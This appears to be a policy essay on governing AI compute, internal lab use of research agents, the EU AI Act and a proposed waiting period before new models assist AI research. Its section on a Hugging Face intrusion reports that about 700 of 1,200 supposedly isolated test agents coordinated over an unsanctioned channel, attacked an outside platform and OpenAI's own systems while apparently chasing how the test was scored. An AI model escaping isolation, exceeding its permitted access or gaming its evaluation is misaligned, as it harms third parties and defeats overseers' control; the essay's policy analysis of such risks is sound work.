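The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and servers usually contain eight H100s.

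| Number format | Memory for one trillion parameters | H100s needed | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed to run a model but not the memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Storing the weights in 4 bits usually reduces quality somewhat, but it makes it possible to run the model on a single server.

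If the model has 100 billion active parameters stored at 4 bits each, the chips must read 50 gigabytes of weights for every token. A server with eight H100s can read about 27,000 gigabytes a second, so one user could get at most about 540 tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, the server would finish 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in less than six hours. Renting it for that long would cost about $220 at $5 per chip-hour, or $45 at $1.

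A service for many people needs more computation. If 10,000 people use the model at the same moment and each receives 20 tokens a second, the chips must perform:

10,000 × 20 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

About 400 H100s could do this at 10 per cent of their peak speed. At 40 per cent, 100 would be fast enough but would run out of memory, because the server also stores intermediate results for each conversation. If these take 1 gigabyte per user, 10,000 conversations and one 8-bit copy of the model fill 11,000 gigabytes, the memory of 138 H100s. The service therefore needs about 140 to 400 chips.

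A service with 10,000 subscribers needs far fewer, since most of them aren't using it at any given moment. The assumption in the table is that 5 per cent are active at once.

| Use | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit copy | 8 | 0.13 million |
| 10,000 subscribers | 24 | 0.38 million |
| 10,000 people at the same moment | 140 to 400 | 2.2 to 6.3 million |
| 200 million subscribers | 140,000 to 400,000 | 2.2 to 6.3 billion |

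Above a limit of 12 million TPP, a foreign data centre needs an American licence to serve Chinese companies. Only the service for 200 million subscribers would exceed that limit.

### Mass use and small-scale misuse

Supporters of chip controls can fairly cite that largest service, which would occupy between 5 and 14 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are available to Chinese companies. Those companies also need chips for research, and publishing the weights does not relieve the shortage. A shortage of chips would also limit a government that wants to run millions of agents or read everyone's messages. Ansari cites Gomes's related argument that restricting access to open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

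Ansari also cites Alexander, who argues that efficient open-weight models have made this kind of control partly obsolete, because their users don't depend on a few large cloud companies. This seems right for small-scale misuse. Someone who rents one server for an afternoon looks like thousands of other customers and falls far below any threshold that Heim and colleagues had in mind for cloud checks. A smaller model doesn't need a data-centre chip. Stored at 4 bits each, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

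Ord expects inference scaling to make open weights somewhat less important, but a small group with one project could still afford the extra computation. With 1,000 times the usual inference, answering 1,000 questions would take a billion tokens. The eight-chip server, working on many questions at once at 10 per cent of its peak speed, could generate these in about three days for roughly $2,800.

Chip and cloud controls therefore limit how many people can use an open model, but hardly affect whether a particular person can. Governments have more influence before publication, when they can require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, as a hostile user would run it. After publication, they can still regulate companies that host the model for others, since those companies have accounts and logs like any other model provider. People who run a copy on their own machines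 have no provider, so Ansari's ratings of inference controls leave them out.

### AI research inside the laboratories

Internal use of models takes place at a few companies with enormous numbers of chips. Governments know where those chips are, but outsiders can't see what the models are doing.

OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code, watch training runs and repair broken experiments. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave a figure of $2,400 for October. This fourfold rise in about two months fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace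 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in November, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents had a 79 per cent success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for inference. OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better task selection.

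Each day, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. This figure measures activity, not quality, and researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor judgement. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on whether this work speeds up AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

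Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models brings the estimate down to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, which implies that Anthropic's pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

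METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help competitors. Readers must therefore take part of the conclusion on trust. Still, released models alone would have given a weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator who waits for a public release will notice such a change late.

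Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

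### The Hugging Face intrusion

Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. No customer had prompted the agents, and OpenAI had not released them to the public.

METR investigated the intrusion in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

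A compute rule would probably have missed the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents generated 10 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, they would have used 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is 0.002 per cent of the American training threshold, and 760 H100s running at 10 per cent of their peak speed could do it in about nine hours. Checks on customers would not have helped either. The attack depended on whether the test machines could reach the internet and each other, and on how quickly somebody noticed.

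A model provider already limits and monitors what its customers' agents do. After an incident like this, a regulator could require the company to apply similar controls to its own tests and keep the logs where the agents can't alter them. Liability law may also matter. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

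### Internal use under the EU AI Act

Experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal use. Ord reads it as requiring oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. Ansari cites Pistillo, who finds that the Act applies to AI systems companies deploy internally, with only narrow exceptions.

Distinguishing AI systems from models makes the two readings easier to reconcile. The Act's rules on AI systems cover a company that puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. The duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP depend more on whether the model is placed on the market. The Act's preamble excuses a company from those duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market.

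An agent that helps build the next commercial model does not fit clearly under any of these provisions. The company could call the agent's work research, while a regulator could call it essential to a future product. If the company runs the agent entirely in California, it is also harder to argue that anyone has put it into service in the EU.

Even on the broader reading, Ansari finds that nobody has worked out what the duties would require for individual uses of a model inside a company. The notice a provider sends the Commission when training crosses the threshold won't show how many copies of the model are doing research. SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring reports on risks from internal use.

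### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a rule aimed directly at research by AI. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Under the outline, a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Outside bodies would test the models, evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and the government could block internal use as well as public release. During a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could make much longer, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

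If a company finished training a new model on 1 March, a 60-day wait before internal use would keep its researchers on the previous model until 30 April while evaluators tested the new one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Critics who want a slower pace object that the wait would achieve little, because research would continue on an only slightly worse model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own estimates.

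| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
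| Six-week delay to one pre-training run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

The delays can be longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again after each new model. Both sets of estimates use the same forecasting project's work, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, and generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by upgrading its research agents in many small steps.

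Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it will require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would postpone AI's benefits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate us from the most dangerous systems, the waits would total only 12 weeks. David Sacks, by contrast, attacked the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

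The wait is easier to justify as time for testing than as a way to slow AI down. Two or three months would let evaluators look for dangerous behaviour before thousands of copies of a model began to change the company's code and training runs. But the wait does nothing unless someone has the power to extend it when the tests go badly.

The proposal also has a gap around API access. It restricts what people may use the model for but doesn't clearly forbid selling the model in the meantime. If a company released the model through an API on the first day, a rival could use it for its own AI research. The provider would then have to distinguish that research from ordinary programming, which would be difficult.

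### What compute records could show

A company's scheduling software records which jobs run on which chips. If the records also name the model and the project, an evaluator could check whether capabilities teams used the new model during the wait.

OpenAI has already published data of roughly this kind. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the chips fell from about a quarter to a tenth, while the total fell by only 2 per cent.

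The restriction was therefore easy to see in records broken down by model, but almost invisible in the total across models. OpenAI concludes that compute freed by a new control will naturally move to other research. The same would happen during a waiting period, so a regulator who saw only a company's total chip-hours or electricity use could not tell whether the company was complying.

Records broken down by model would also miss some violations. At Fable 5.2's output price, $2,400 buys 60 million tokens. If 1,000 researchers at a company each used that many every day, the company would need about 1,400 H100s, assuming the model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips run at 10 per cent of peak speed. Use of such a small share of a frontier company's chips could easily be mistaken for testing or serving customers. Researchers could also send their requests through the company's public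 API, where they would be recorded with customers' traffic.

The evaluator would therefore need staff account and agent logs as well as chip records, and would have to read a sample of the work. Anthropic's 14-day commitment bars only research meant to improve future models' capabilities, so the new model may still do safety research. But a tool that finds errors in a training run can serve either purpose, and its chip-hours look the same either way. Westover and Sheffield's approach would count doubtful work as capabilities research, which would make cheating harder but also delay some genuine safety work.

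Lifland would rather cap the total compute a company may use for AI research and development. A cap is easier to check because the evaluator only has to add up chip-hours, without knowing which model helped with which experiment. It would also remove the incentive to switch from a restricted model to another, since both would draw on the same allowance. The evaluator would still have to confirm that chips listed as serving customers were doing so, and if a company wanted an exemption for safety research, the evaluator would again have to distinguish that research from other AI research.
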